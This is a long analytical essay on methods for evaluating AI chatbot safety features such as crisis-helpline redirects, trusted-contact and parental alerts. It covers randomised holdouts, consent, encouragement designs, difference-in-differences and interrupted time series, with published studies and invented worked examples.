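As of early December 2026, no randomised test of a protection feature in an AI chatbot is public. Companies may have run such tests and kept the results private, as TikTok did.

Some randomised studies come close to testing protection features. *Generative Experiences for Digital Mental Health Interventions* (2026) compared two versions of an AI activity for people under stress, but both had the same automated moderation and daily human review, and nobody was flagged as at risk. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people either to talk to the companion chatbot Replika for three weeks or to do a task without AI. Its results can inform whether people should use such a chatbot, but they don't show whether a warning or redirect makes it safer.

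Most other studies still use test conversations. One of them, *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), found that companion apps gave crisis referrals in 5.4% of tests in which the user expressed suicidal thoughts, compared with 82.9% for general chatbots. This suggests that a trial of redirects would be most informative in companion apps, most of which don't currently give users a referral. A redirect would add little in a general chatbot that already recommends a helpline.

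### The objection to withholding help

Many people would think it wrong to hide a helpline from someone who has just said they want to die, whatever researchers might learn from it. In the invented example at the start, a redirect averted 9 serious harms among 100,000 people in crisis. If half of those people had been in a holdout, four or five of them would have come to harm that the redirect could have prevented.

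The usual defence of a trial is that nobody knows whether the feature makes people better off, a state of uncertainty that medical researchers call equipoise. There is reason to doubt that crisis redirects help. The tailored message in the Dutch trial did not increase use of the helpline link, and Ajmani and colleagues found that some users become frustrated with repeated referrals. If a redirect does more harm than good, a company that launches it for everyone exposes all its users to that harm and has no comparison group with which to detect it.

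But the doubt is stronger for some features than for others. Talking to a helpline does seem to relieve distress in the short term, so it would be hard to defend an experiment that removed every route to human help. Most chatbot trials wouldn't need to do that. For example, someone in a holdout group that doesn't see Claude's banner could still get a referral in the model's reply. The large outreach trial among outpatients with frequent suicidal thoughts is a precedent, because participants in every group could use any other health services, according to the research blog The Mental Elf. The case for a holdout is even stronger for parental alerts, because a mistaken or badly timed alert can do serious damage at home.

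With trigger logging, if someone in a holdout dies, there will be a record that the classifier flagged that person and that the company deliberately did not show them the redirect. Companies already facing lawsuits over suicides may refuse to run such a test for that reason alone.

A smaller holdout leaves fewer people without the feature but requires a larger study. The study of suicide attempts described earlier needed 28,000 people in each of two equal groups. With only 5% of people in the holdout, it would need about 295,000 people in total, but fewer than 15,000 would go without the feature. This is feasible for a product the size of ChatGPT but not for a small app.

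#### Comparing two versions

An experiment could instead give everyone some form of help and randomise which form they get. Some candidates come from *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a survey in which participants ranked six possible chatbot replies to a message disclosing suicidal thoughts. Their favourite was for the chatbot to acknowledge what the person had said and then show standard crisis resources. They were split over connecting the person to a human immediately, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last. With opinion so divided, it is hard to argue that either including or omitting this connection would wrong the people in the experiment.

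A trial comparing two versions shows which is better, but both could be useless or harmful. It also has to detect a smaller difference. Suppose 5% of people would attempt suicide without any redirect, and one version cuts attempts by 10% while the other cuts them by 7%. Distinguishing the two versions would take about 300,000 people per group, compared with 28,000 to distinguish the better one from no redirect. In practice a company would probably compare helpline contacts instead, and would still not know whether either version prevents harm.

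Varying the wording or timing of the redirect is easier to justify than withholding it, since everyone still gets it. For example, a chatbot could show it immediately or one reply later. But such a small change may have no measurable effect on what happens to people over the following month. Researchers would learn more from a delay of several weeks, but the people waiting would effectively be a holdout group.

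#### Releasing the feature in random order

If a company can't launch a feature for everyone at once, a lottery is a fair way to decide who gets it first. People still waiting serve as the comparison group. This design could suit alerts, which depend on a limited number of human reviewers.

The argument is weaker for a banner, which a company could switch on for everyone in a day. The company would have to delay the launch on purpose, and people in crisis during the delay would not see the banner, as in any other holdout.

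A short delay also leaves little time for harm to occur. Suppose 5% of a high-risk group would attempt suicide within a year, spread evenly over that time. About 0.8% would do so during an eight-week delay. To detect a 10% reduction, the study would need about 190,000 people per group, compared with 28,000 for a full-year study. Attempts are more common soon after a crisis than this assumes, so the required number would be somewhat smaller. Once everyone has the feature, the study also has no comparison group for measuring effects a year later.

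#### Stopping early

An independent board, like those medical trials often have, could review the results while the experiment is running and stop it if one group is clearly doing worse. The board would follow rules set in advance and would see the outcomes for each group before the company's staff did.

It could not protect the first participants, though. In the study with 28,000 people per group, the board might take its first look when the first 2,800 in each group had completed follow-up. At the expected rates, the holdout would have about 140 suicide attempts and the group with the redirect about 126. That gap could easily be due to chance, so the board would have to let the experiment continue. Hospital and death records also arrive months late.

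Frequent checks also make false positives more likely. If the feature does nothing and the board looks at the results five times, applying the usual 5% test each time, it has about a 14% chance of seeing a false effect. To avoid this, the board has to demand stronger evidence at the early checks. Even then, trials that stop early because the results look good tend to exaggerate the benefit. A board that the company appoints will be convincing only if it can stop the experiment and publish its reasons without the company's permission.

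### Consent

The studies above handled consent differently. The Dutch trial asked for informed consent, and visitors who declined took the ordinary self-test instead. Participants in the ResourceBot study also consented, after reading a form stating that nobody was monitoring their answers in real time. Koko relied on its terms and conditions, which allowed it to share users' posts for research, and Harvard's ethics board approved the analysis of the anonymous data afterwards. Twitter's own legal, privacy, policy and research departments reviewed its experiment.

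Dutch-style consent is clearly better for participants, but would be difficult to obtain when a redirect fires. Someone in a suicidal crisis can't properly consider a research form, and reading one could delay help or end the conversation. If the form included the fact that some people won't see a helpline banner, participants would also learn that the banner exists.

A company could ask for consent much earlier, such as when someone opens an account, in a notice separate from the terms of service. The notice could explain that safety messages vary between users for research, describe what data the study would use, and offer an easy way to opt out. The company could then randomly assign only the people who agreed, so the groups would still be comparable. The results might not apply to those who declined, who may be more private or more distrustful of institutions, and possibly less willing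 to call a helpline. Many of those who agreed would also have forgotten doing so months later.

For teenagers, a company would usually need a parent's permission as well. It would have to ask all families in advance, because asking after a crisis would reveal the crisis to the parent. The study would miss some of the teenagers at greatest risk, because their parents would refuse or the teenagers wouldn't want them involved.

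Jaroszewski and colleagues ask how much people should know about experiments on health apps, and whether these experiments should have to offer a better benefit-to-risk ratio because the apps' users may be vulnerable. For chatbots, a reasonable minimum would be to have an ethics board outside the company review each experiment before it starts. Comparing two wordings of a banner might need only a general notice and an opt-out, but withholding the banner altogether should require explicit consent in advance.

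## Alerts that users or parents must switch on

A company can test some features without withholding them from anyone. Trusted Contact and ChatGPT's parental alerts cover only people who have signed up, so OpenAI could leave sign-up open to everyone and randomise who gets an invitation. Simply comparing people who enrolled with people who didn't could mislead, because those groups differ before any alert goes out.

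### Who signs up

People who enrol may be at higher risk than other users. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, whose nonprofit runs support groups for people with suicidal thoughts, told NPR that members liked the idea of choosing a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT "may" suggest Trusted Contact to someone who seems to be struggling with suicidal thoughts. If many people enrol after that suggestion, enrolled users will come to harm more often than users who haven't enrolled, and the feature will look dangerous even if it helps.

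On the other hand, users who enroll may be better supported than those who don't, since they need someone to nominate as a contact. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, told NPR that people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts may be more reluctant to sign up. In that case, enrolled users would do better than others even if the alerts had no effect.

The best data on who signs up come from the University of Bristol, which asks students at registration whether it may notify an emergency contact if it has serious concerns about their mental health. *Notifying university students' emergency contacts in mental health emergencies* (2023) found that 91.2% of 29,799 students agreed in 2020. Students with probable depression had 37% lower odds of agreeing, which means roughly 88% of them agreed, compared with 92% of other students.

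Linton, Biddle and colleagues (2022), in *Barriers to students opting-in to universities notifying emergency contacts*, asked Bristol students why they had refused to opt in. The most common reason was that they didn't want their contact to worry. Some had abusive families or no living parents, while others were so close to their parents that they saw no need for the scheme. People who don't enrol can therefore include both those with the least support and those with the most, and a chatbot company has little information to tell them apart.

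Selection also makes it hard to interpret a study that Meta carried out with the University of Chicago. The study followed about 1,000 teenagers and their parents and found that parental involvement had little effect on problematic use of social media, according to testimony reported in the Albuquerque Journal's *New Mexico's case against parent company of Facebook, Instagram enters third week*. Parents' efforts may not work, but if parents step in mainly when a teenager already has a problem, their efforts could help a good deal and still show no benefit in this kind of comparison.

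### How many people sign up

OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact has seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. It probably has them, because OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* says the company may record whether a contact accepts an invitation, declines it or lets it expire.

The feature is also hard to find, as NPR's September 2026 test showed, and users have to switch it on in the settings. Whiteside found the steps simple but thought they might be harder for someone very upset. Holly Wilcox, director of a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, said it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency. Parents have to find their controls too. Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen* describes how a parent enters the teenager's email address or phone number, selects "My child" and sends an invitation.

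Other companies' figures suggest that uptake of such features is usually very low. *Fewer than 1% of parents use social media tools* reports numbers that Discord and Snapchat gave the US Senate in 2024. Snapchat had 60 million daily users under 18, and parents had linked to 400,000 of them. On Discord, parents had linked to 15,500 children's accounts worldwide, although the platform had about 2.7 million monthly users under 18 in the United States alone. Meta and TikTok gave no detailed figures.

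Parents report much higher use. In a survey by the polling company Ipsos (2023), 29% of parents whose children used video or image sharing apps said they used the apps' parental controls. Some may have meant controls on the phone, and some may have overstated their use. Among parents who didn't use controls, 60% said they trusted their children and 29% said they didn't know about them.

How an organisation asks people to enrol greatly affects how many do. *Simplification and defaults affect adoption and impact of technology*, by Bergman, Lasky-Fink and Rogers, describes a randomised trial of alerts to parents about absences, missing homework and low grades. The trial covered 6,976 students at 12 schools in Washington, DC. The table compares its results with other figures, including those for two Instagram features, which come from SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool*.

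| Feature | How people join | Share who join |
|---|---|---|
| Snapchat parental tools | Parent links accounts | 0.7% |
| Instagram break reminders | Teenager turns on a setting | 1.8% |
| Instagram night-time quiet mode | Teenager turns on a setting | 8.7% |
| School alerts | Parent signs up online with a password from the school | Under 1% |
| School alerts | Parent replies to a text message | 11% |
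| School alerts | School enrols parents, who can opt out | 95% |
| Bristol emergency contacts | University asks every student at registration | 91% |

The Instagram figures come from internal documents shown in court in August 2026. When Meta launched the break reminders in 2021, it announced that more than 90% of teenagers who set them kept them on, but 90% of the 1.8% of accounts that set them is only 1.6% of accounts. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that use has since improved significantly and that Meta later turned the features on by default for teenagers.

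In the school trial, parents who signed up tended to have higher-achieving children and to be more involved in their education already, so comparing them with other parents would have overstated the benefit of the alerts. In the randomised comparison, automatic enrolment raised average grades slightly and reduced course failures by about 9%, while the two opt-in methods produced no reliable gains.

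### Randomising the invitation

An encouragement design applies the same idea to features that people must choose to use. *Assessing the effect of an influenza vaccine in an encouragement design* (Hirano, Imbens and colleagues, 2000) analysed a trial that randomised encouragement to have a flu vaccine because withholding the vaccine would have been unethical.

For Trusted Contact, OpenAI would randomly choose some users and show them an invitation to enrol. Everyone else could still find the feature in the settings. After a year, evaluators would compare all the invited users with all the others, whether or not they enrolled, and then calculate:

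effect of enrolling = (harm rate if invited − harm rate if not) ÷ (enrolment rate if invited − enrolment rate if not)

Suppose 8% of invited users enrol, compared with 2% of the others, and 1.97% of invited users come to serious harm, compared with 2.00% of the others. The effect is −0.03 ÷ 0.06, or −0.5 percentage points. In groups of 100,000, the invitation leads 6,000 more people to enrol, and 30 fewer people come to serious harm. If the invitation reduces harm only by getting people to enrol, all 30 must be among those 6,000.

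The next table gives two invented sets of results for this experiment. In one, the people who enrol are at higher risk than other users, and in the other they are better supported.

| People who came to harm | Enrolled users at higher risk | Enrolled users better supported |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 invited users who enrolled | 240 (3.0%) | 40 (0.5%) |
| 92,000 invited users who did not | 1,730 (1.9%) | 1,930 (2.1%) |
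| All 100,000 invited users | 1,970 | 1,970 |
| All 100,000 users without an invitation | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The last two rows give the right answer of −0.5 points in both cases. A reader who compared the first two rows would wrongly conclude that Trusted Contact raises the risk of harm by more than half in one case and cuts it by three-quarters in the other.

This answer applies only to people who enrol because of the invitation. Extending it to everyone requires strong assumptions, such as that the effect is the same for all (*Bounds on Average Treatment Effects*, 2023). The answer would help OpenAI decide whether to promote Trusted Contact more widely, but it wouldn't show whether the feature could help the people Lockman describes, who might refuse any invitation.

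The calculation also assumes that the invitation discourages nobody from enrolling. Some users who would have enrolled on their own might refuse because repeated prompts annoy them. It further assumes that one person's invitation doesn't affect anyone in the other group. If an invited teenager has a sister in the other group, the invitation could lead their parents to link both accounts. Assigning whole families to the same group would limit this.

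### When the invitation itself has an effect

The most doubtful assumption is that an invitation affects harm only by getting people to enrol. Someone who reads "Who would you want us to contact?" might call a friend that evening without opening the settings, and a parent invited to link accounts might ask how their teenager is feeling.

Even a tiny effect of this kind matters, because everyone in the invited group sees the message but few enrol because of it. If the invitation alone prevented 10 of the 30 harms, enrolling prevented the other 20 among 6,000 people, an effect of −0.33 points. If the invitation alone prevented all 30, the formula would still give −0.5 even though Trusted Contact had no effect.

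This may have happened in the flu trial. Hirano and colleagues estimated that encouragement helped people who would have been vaccinated anyway about as much as it helped those it persuaded. The vaccine can't explain a benefit to people who would have had it with or without encouragement.

Evaluators could check for the same problem by adding a third group, who would get a message of similar length that encouraged them to think about whom they could turn to but didn't mention Trusted Contact. A week later, evaluators would ask all three groups in a survey whether they had talked to anyone about how they were feeling. If the third group's message led to more conversations, evaluators could no longer rely on the simple formula. They could then compare the invited group with the third group, provided both messages prompted conversations equally often. Measuring conversations rather than harm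 would allow a much smaller sample for this check, because conversations are far more common.

Evaluators could also look at when the harms occurred, because an alert can't prevent a harm if the system never detected a risk. If most of the reduction is among people whose conversations never triggered a warning or a notice, something other than the alerts must be responsible. It might be the invitation or enrolment itself, since nominating a friend can start a conversation as soon as the friend receives the request. The formula counts that conversation as part of the benefit of enrolling, so it doesn't measure the effect of the alerts alone.

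If doubts remain, evaluators can report a range. Spieker, Greevy and colleagues (2020) developed this approach in *Bounding the local average treatment effect in an instrumental variable analysis*, for a mobile health programme. In the example, if evaluators think the invitation alone prevented between 0 and 10 harms, the effect of enrolling lies between −0.5 and −0.33 points, before allowing for chance.

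### The cost of low enrolment

An encouragement design needs a very large sample. According to the World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited*, the sample must grow by a factor of 1/p², where p is the difference in enrolment between the groups. If the difference is 6 percentage points, the study needs about 278 times (1 ÷ 0.06²) as many people as one in which everyone in one group enrols and nobody in the other does.

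The sample-size formula from earlier gives a similar answer. With full uptake, detecting a fall in harm from 2.0% to 1.5% takes about 11,000 people per group. Detecting a fall from 2.00% to 1.97% takes about 3.4 million per group. The ratio is slightly above 278 because the rule doesn't account for the smaller chance variation at lower harm rates.

The penalty is smaller if the people who respond to the invitation benefit more than others would. Suppose enrolling reduces harm by 0.5 points for them but would reduce it by only 0.25 points on average if everyone enrolled. The effect in the full-uptake trial would then be half as large, so that trial would need about four times as many people. The encouragement design would need about 70 times that larger number.

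Evaluators often overestimate how much an invitation will raise enrolment. J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, warns that overestimating uptake can leave a study far too small. If the invitation raised enrolment from 2% to 4% instead of 8%, the multiplier would be 2,500. Bergman and colleagues surveyed education officials, who overestimated by about 40 percentage points the share of parents who would sign up through the standard process.

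It would therefore be worth improving the invitation before starting the study. A company could ask people to choose a contact when they open an account, much as Bristol does at registration. If that raised enrolment to 40%, compared with 2% without the question, the study would need only about seven times as many people as a trial with full uptake. Automatic enrolment would reduce that number further, but a company can't make a friend accept the role, and ChatGPT's parental controls need the agreement of both parent and teenager.

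### What happens after an alert arrives

If an encouragement study finds no benefit, the alerts may have arrived too late, or the contacts may have done nothing or made matters worse by getting in touch. The company needs information from the people who receive the alerts to find out which of these happened.

The company can measure delivery from its own logs, including emails that bounce and messages that nobody opens. Delay is harder to measure because the company sees only part of it. Suppose a system detects a risk at 11:10 p.m. and sends a notice at 11:50, but the contact is asleep, reads it at 7:15 the next morning and calls at 7:30. The company has met its target of reviewing a case within an hour, but the user has waited more than eight hours for a call. OpenAI warns that a trusted contact may not always be able to respond right away.

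A short survey could cover the rest. Three days after an alert, the company could ask the recipient:

- When did you see the notice?
- Did you get in touch, and if so, when?
- What happened next? (The choices might include a supportive talk, professional help, a call to emergency services, an argument or nothing.)
- Have you been told about any further concerns, and what do you take it to mean if you haven't?

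Repeat alerts matter because a parent may take silence to mean that the danger has passed. Tech Times UK reports that neither of the two alerts in Common Sense Media's later test was repeated, although the sensitive conversations continued.

The user should get a separate survey, because a parent may remember a supportive talk that the teenager experienced as an interrogation. This survey should be about whether anyone got in touch, whether it helped, and whether the user now tells the chatbot less. The company can also count how many users remove their contact or unlink their account in the weeks after an alert, which doesn't depend on survey responses.

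These surveys describe what follows an alert but have no comparison group. Most people who don't get an invitation haven't named a contact, so the company has nobody to survey about them. It can still ask users in both randomised groups whether anyone has checked on them recently and whether that led to help or conflict.

Many recipients won't reply to the survey. Suppose 300 of 1,000 do, and 240 of those (80%) say they contacted the user. The true share among all 1,000 could be from 24%, if none of the others contacted the user, to 94%, if they all did. People who ignored the alert may well ignore the survey too, so the true share is probably below 80%. To narrow the range, the company could choose 100 of the 700 who didn't reply at random and try much harder to reach them, for instance by phone. If it reached them all and 40 had contacted the user, the best estimate for the whole group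 would be 52%.

Survey replies about enrolment can also be wrong. Only 10% of Bristol students answered the survey by Linton and colleagues, and 54% of respondents were unsure whether they had agreed to the emergency-contact scheme. Among those who remembered a decision, 58% said they had agreed, but university records from other years show rates above 90%. A company should therefore use its own records to measure enrolment.

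Data on harm should also come from records, because users' answers may be missing. *ITT Analysis of Randomized Encouragement Design Studies with Missing-Data* (Zhou, Wang and Li, 2005) proposed ways to correct for missing outcomes, but such corrections depend on assumptions about the people whose outcomes are missing. In the example with 100,000 users per group, if just 30 invited users who came to harm did not answer, a useless feature could appear to have the whole benefit.

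Smaller schemes may produce too few alerts for any statistical analysis. The University of Bristol contacted the parents of 36 students in one academic year, although 94% of students had consented, according to HuffPost UK's *How Bristol University Is Trying To Prevent Student Suicides*. With so few cases, evaluators would learn more by interviewing every willing family.

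## Staggered rollouts and launch dates

Companies often release a feature in some places before others, for reasons that have nothing to do with research. Meta's chatbot alerts, for example, reached parents in four countries first, so teenagers elsewhere can serve as a comparison group until the alerts arrive there. Researchers usually analyse such a gap with difference-in-differences, which Baker, Callaway and colleagues call arguably the most popular quasi-experimental design (*Difference-in-Differences Designs*, 2026). A quasi-experiment uses events that resemble an experiment in some way but that nobody randomised.

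### Comparing changes instead of levels

Difference-in-differences measures how much more one group changed than another:

effect = (after − before, with the feature) − (after − before, without it)

Suppose emergency visits for self-harm fall from 50 to 44 per 100,000 teenagers in the countries that get alerts, and from 40 to 38 in those that don't. The estimated effect is −6 − (−2) = −4, or 4 fewer visits per 100,000. Comparing only the later figures, 44 and 38, would make the alerts look harmful, while comparing before and after only in the countries with alerts would give an estimate of 6 fewer visits.

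The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the alerts, visits would have changed by the same amount in both groups of countries. The groups can start at different levels. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues explain in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) that the groups can even differ in ways that affect the outcome, as long as those differences matter equally before and after the launch. This assumption is easier to satisfy than requiring the groups to be alike, but nobody can check it directly because nobody can observe what would have happened without the alerts.

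The assumption fails if a company launches first in countries where visits have just spiked, because visits there would probably have fallen anyway. It can also hold for percentage changes but not for absolute ones. If visits fall by 5% everywhere and the alerts do nothing, the rates go from 50 to 47.5 and from 40 to 38, and the formula gives an effect of −0.5. Evaluators should therefore decide in advance whether they expect percentage or absolute changes to be parallel. The method also assumes that a feature has no effect before its launch, and that releasing it in one place doesn't affect people in another.

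Evaluators usually check whether the groups moved in parallel before the launch. Roth and colleagues warn that these checks often miss differences large enough to matter. In noisy quarterly data, a gap that widens by one visit per quarter could easily go unnoticed, yet over four quarters it would account for the whole effect of −4. Evaluators can learn more by asking how far the trends would have to depart from parallel to change the conclusion. If the largest departure before the launch was 1.5 visits, and evaluators assume that the departure afterwards was no larger, the effect lies between −5.5 and −2.5, before allowing for chance.

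### Who chooses the order

Many features are released in different places on more than two dates. If a lottery decides the order, the rollout is a stepped-wedge trial. Every place starts without the feature, and at regular intervals a randomly chosen batch of places gets it, until all of them have it. Because the order is random, places that get the feature early should have the same underlying trends, on average, as places that get it late.

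If the company chooses the rollout order, evaluators have to find out how it chose. A company might start with its largest markets, with countries where regulators are pressing it, or with languages in which its classifier works best. In any of these cases, harm could be following a different trend among the users who get the feature first than among those who get it later.

Even when the rollout order is random, evaluators need to compare places with the feature to places without it in the same month. They can't pool all the months, because the months with the feature come later. If self-harm rises when schools reopen in the autumn, a useless feature that spread between June and December would look harmful.

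The number of places also matters more than the number of users. Suppose a company has six regions and randomly picks three to go first, which it can do in 20 ways. Even if the feature does nothing, the most lopsided result possible, in one direction or the other, will turn up in 2 of those 20, or 10% of the time, so no result could pass the usual 5% test, even with a hundred million users in each region. With eight regions, four of them going first, there are 70 ways, and the figure falls to about 3%.

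### How the usual regression goes wrong

When a feature has several release dates, researchers have traditionally used a two-way fixed effects regression. It gives each group its own starting level and each period a shift that all groups share, then estimates a single number for the feature's effect. Of the 100 most cited papers in the *American Economic Review* from 2015 to 2019, 26 used this method, according to *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, 2021). The regression can give badly wrong answers when the feature's effect changes over time.

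In this invented example, the outcome is a distress score that would stay at 10 without the feature.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, which gets the feature in period 2 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Group B, which gets the feature in period 3 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

The feature lowers A's score by 1 in period 2 and by 2 in period 3, and it lowers B's score by 1 in period 3. The average of these three effects is −1.33.

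The regression instead averages two comparisons. From period 1 to period 2, A falls by 1 and B stays the same, which correctly gives −1. From period 2 to period 3, B falls by 1, but so does A, because the feature is still taking effect. The regression treats A's fall as what would have happened to B anyway, so it gives an effect of 0 when the true effect on B is −1. The average is −0.5, well under half the true figure.

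Economists call the second comparison a forbidden comparison because it uses a group that already has the feature as a control. If A's score had dropped to 5 in period 3, the regression would have given +1, and a feature that helped both groups would have appeared to harm them.

The error mainly concerns long-term effects. In the example, the regression adds A's effect in period 2 to half of B's effect in period 3 and subtracts half of A's effect in period 3. *Regression Not-to-the-Mean* (2026), which illustrates the problem with overdose deaths, explains that this negative weight tends to fall on early adopters in late periods. For protection features, early adopters' later outcomes show whether a benefit lasts.

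### Using only groups that are still waiting

Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, avoid the problem by never using a group that already has the feature for comparison. They estimate a separate effect for each launch group in each period:

effect on group g in period t = (change in g since its last period without the feature) − (change over the same time in groups without the feature)

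The comparison groups can be those that never get the feature or those that have not received it yet. Evaluators then average the separate effects to suit their question, such as by launch date or by time since launch.

With only A and B, this method gives −1 for A in period 2 but no estimate for period 3, when both groups have the feature. Adding a group C that never gets the feature and stays at 10 makes it possible to estimate the period 3 effects. A's effect in period 3 is then (8 − 10) − (10 − 10), or −2, and B's is (9 − 10) − (10 − 10), or −1. The average of all three effects is −1.33, the correct value.

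Abraham and Sun (2018), in *Estimating Dynamic Treatment Effects in Event Studies with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, do something similar within a regression. They estimate a separate effect for each launch group in each period relative to its launch, then average the groups' effects for the same relative period, weighting each group by its size. In the example, if the groups are equally large, the effect grows from −1 in the launch period to −2 one period later.

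Abraham and Sun also show that the usual check for differences in trends before launch can mislead. If effects differ between launch groups, a standard regression mixes effects from after the launch into its estimates for the periods before, and can show a difference in trends where none exists. In their study of 2,813 older patients, estimates from the standard method suggested that a hospital stay lowered medical spending and raised earnings. With their own method, spending rose and earnings fell, which is far more believable.

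The newer methods typically discard more data, so their estimates are less precise (*When can we get away with using the two-way fixed effects regression?*, 2025). They also can't correct for people choosing their own start dates. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) used Callaway and Sant'Anna's method, among others, to study open-source software projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor at different times. If developers tend to adopt such a tool just before a burst of work, that burst will look like an effect of the tool. The same could happen with Trusted Contact if people name a contact when they feel a crisis coming.

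### Facebook's arrival at US colleges

The best-known study of this kind on technology and mental health is about a whole product, Facebook, rather than a single feature. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other colleges over the next two and a half years. Users needed an email address from a college where Facebook had opened, so access at each college began on a definite date. By September 2005, about 85% of students at colleges with access had a profile.

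In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) established when Facebook opened to each of 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of its front page, which listed the colleges that had access. They combined these dates with more than 430,000 responses to a national student health survey that ran twice a year from 2000 to 2008. The survey asked about symptoms such as hopelessness and suicidal thoughts, and about diagnoses and treatment.

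After Facebook arrived, an index of poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations. Braghieri and colleagues estimate that this is equivalent to depression rising from 25 to 27 students in every 100, or to about a fifth of the effect of losing a job on mental health.

The rollout order was not random. Selective colleges got Facebook earlier, and their students already had worse mental health. Difference-in-differences allows for that existing gap as long as the trends were parallel, and the researchers found no sign of diverging trends in the eight semesters before Facebook arrived. The result also held when they let each launch group have its own steady trend, which lowered the estimate only slightly, to 0.077.

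The researchers' most convincing check compares students at the same college in the same survey, so it doesn't need parallel trends between colleges. In spring 2006, for example, a first-year student at Harvard had had access to Facebook at college for one semester, and a final-year student for more than three. The researchers again found worse mental health among students with longer exposure.

The study also shows the regression problem in real data. The estimated harm grew over the semesters after Facebook's arrival under the newer methods but looked flat under the standard regression, probably because the regression used colleges that already had Facebook as its comparison group. But the newer methods could follow the effect for only two semesters beyond the one in which Facebook arrived, because after that no colleges without Facebook were left for comparison.

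The survey didn't record who used Facebook, so the estimate covers everyone at a college, including students without an account whose friends had one. Braghieri and colleagues think most of the effect was on users. An effect only on the 15% without a profile would have to be about 0.57 standard deviations, which is implausibly large. The result also doesn't seem to come from Facebook making students more willing to admit to problems. After it arrived, they didn't skip fewer of the mental-health questions or report more of other stigmatised experiences, such as illegal drug use.

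This evidence is strong for a design without randomisation, but it took roughly 360,000 responses to get a 95% confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.15 standard deviations. Students at the same college share a launch date and much else, so the study was only as precise as a simple randomised experiment with about 3,700 students. Few protection features are likely to change users' lives as much as Facebook did, so a similar study of a crisis redirect could easily miss a real benefit.

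### When everyone gets the feature at once

If a feature reaches everyone on the same day, no group is left for comparison. Evaluators can still use an interrupted time series, which extends the trend from before the launch and compares it with what happened afterwards:

outcome = starting level + trend × month + jump at launch + change in trend × months since launch

The last two terms are the estimated effect. Patel's study of the 988 line used the same idea when it forecast suicide deaths from data on earlier years.

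For example, suppose teenagers' contacts with a helpline rise steadily from 500 to 610 a month over the year before a chatbot gets a crisis redirect. At that rate, there would be 620 the next month. If there are 700 instead, the redirect appears to have produced 80 extra contacts.

But the company may have updated its model in the same week, so that the chatbot mentions helplines more often. Or a newspaper may have reported a teenager's death, prompting worried parents and teenagers to call. Either could account for some or all of the 80, and the series would look the same whatever the cause. Such coincidences are likely, because companies often announce protection features while a death or a lawsuit is in the news.

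Waiting can help with a news story, because public attention usually fades within weeks, but not with a model update, whose effect may last as long as the feature's. Evaluators would then need a second series that the update affects but the redirect doesn't, such as contacts from a country that has the updated model but not yet the redirect. Adding this series makes the study a difference-in-differences. England was a similar comparison in the 988 research.

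The same confusion arises when researchers follow individuals. In *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019) studied how people behaved after moderators of a debating forum on Reddit removed one of their comments. Their behaviour changed, but the change might have come from whatever led them to write the comment. The researchers therefore used the delay, often of several hours, between a comment and its removal. They compared people whose comment the moderators had already removed with people whose comment they had not yet removed. Removal did make people less likely to break the rules again immediately. The other changes in the time series, such as those in toxic language and activity, no longer looked like effects of removal.

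Parental alerts involve a delay too, because human reviewers check each case. Evaluators could compare teenagers whose parents have just received an alert with teenagers whose cases are still in the queue. The comparison would be fair only if reviewers took cases in order of arrival. If they take the most urgent first, the teenagers with alerts will be in greater danger from the start.

### A warning on a pornography site

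An evaluation from the University of Tasmania shows how much can go wrong with launch dates, even when a company supplies data. In February 2021, Pornhub began warning people in the United Kingdom whose searches suggested an interest in sexual images of children. On 11 March 2022, it added a simple chatbot. Both the warning and the chatbot told people that the material is illegal and directed them to Stop It Now, a confidential helpline for people worried about their own behaviour.

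Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, counted 4,400,960 warnings during the project. The share of searches that triggered one fell significantly between July 2021 and June 2023. The decline alone is weak evidence that the warning worked, since the site's users or its other safeguards could have changed over those two years. The data also begin five months after the warning was introduced, so they can't show whether introducing it reduced these searches.

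The chatbot's launch gives a better test, but Pornhub's owner, Aylo, supplied no search figures for mid-January to 7 March 2022. Only three days of data separate this gap of more than seven weeks from the launch, and an interrupted time series is weakest when the missing data are right next to the interruption.

The most useful evidence comes from July 2023, when the site switched the chatbot off for four weeks. Scanlan and colleagues compared that month with July 2021 and July 2022.

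| July | Warning text | Chatbot | Share of searches that triggered the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Original | Not yet launched | 0.101% |
| 2022 | Original | On | 0.080% |
| 2023 | Third version | Off | 0.088% |

The share was a fifth lower with the chatbot on than a year earlier, and it rose 9% once the chatbot was off. Switching a feature off is a good check because, to explain both changes, an unrelated event would have to lower searches when the chatbot was switched on and raise them when it was switched off.

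Two findings weaken this result. About two-thirds of the fall remained while the chatbot was off, which could be due to a lasting effect of the chatbot, a general decline, or the new warning texts that the site introduced in May and June 2023. After the chatbot came back in August, the share of searches was not detectably different from its level before the chatbot existed, although the evaluators had less than a month of data from after its return.

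Scanlan and colleagues conclude that the warning and chatbot reduced searches. The evidence is suggestive for the chatbot and weaker for the warning. Almost 82% of the sessions with a warning had only one, and they suggest that these people were deterred. But some may have typed an ambiguous word by accident and would never have repeated it anyway. Others may have gone to a different site, which the data can't show. Someone who returns on another device or in a private window also counts as a new session, so one person can account for several sessions.

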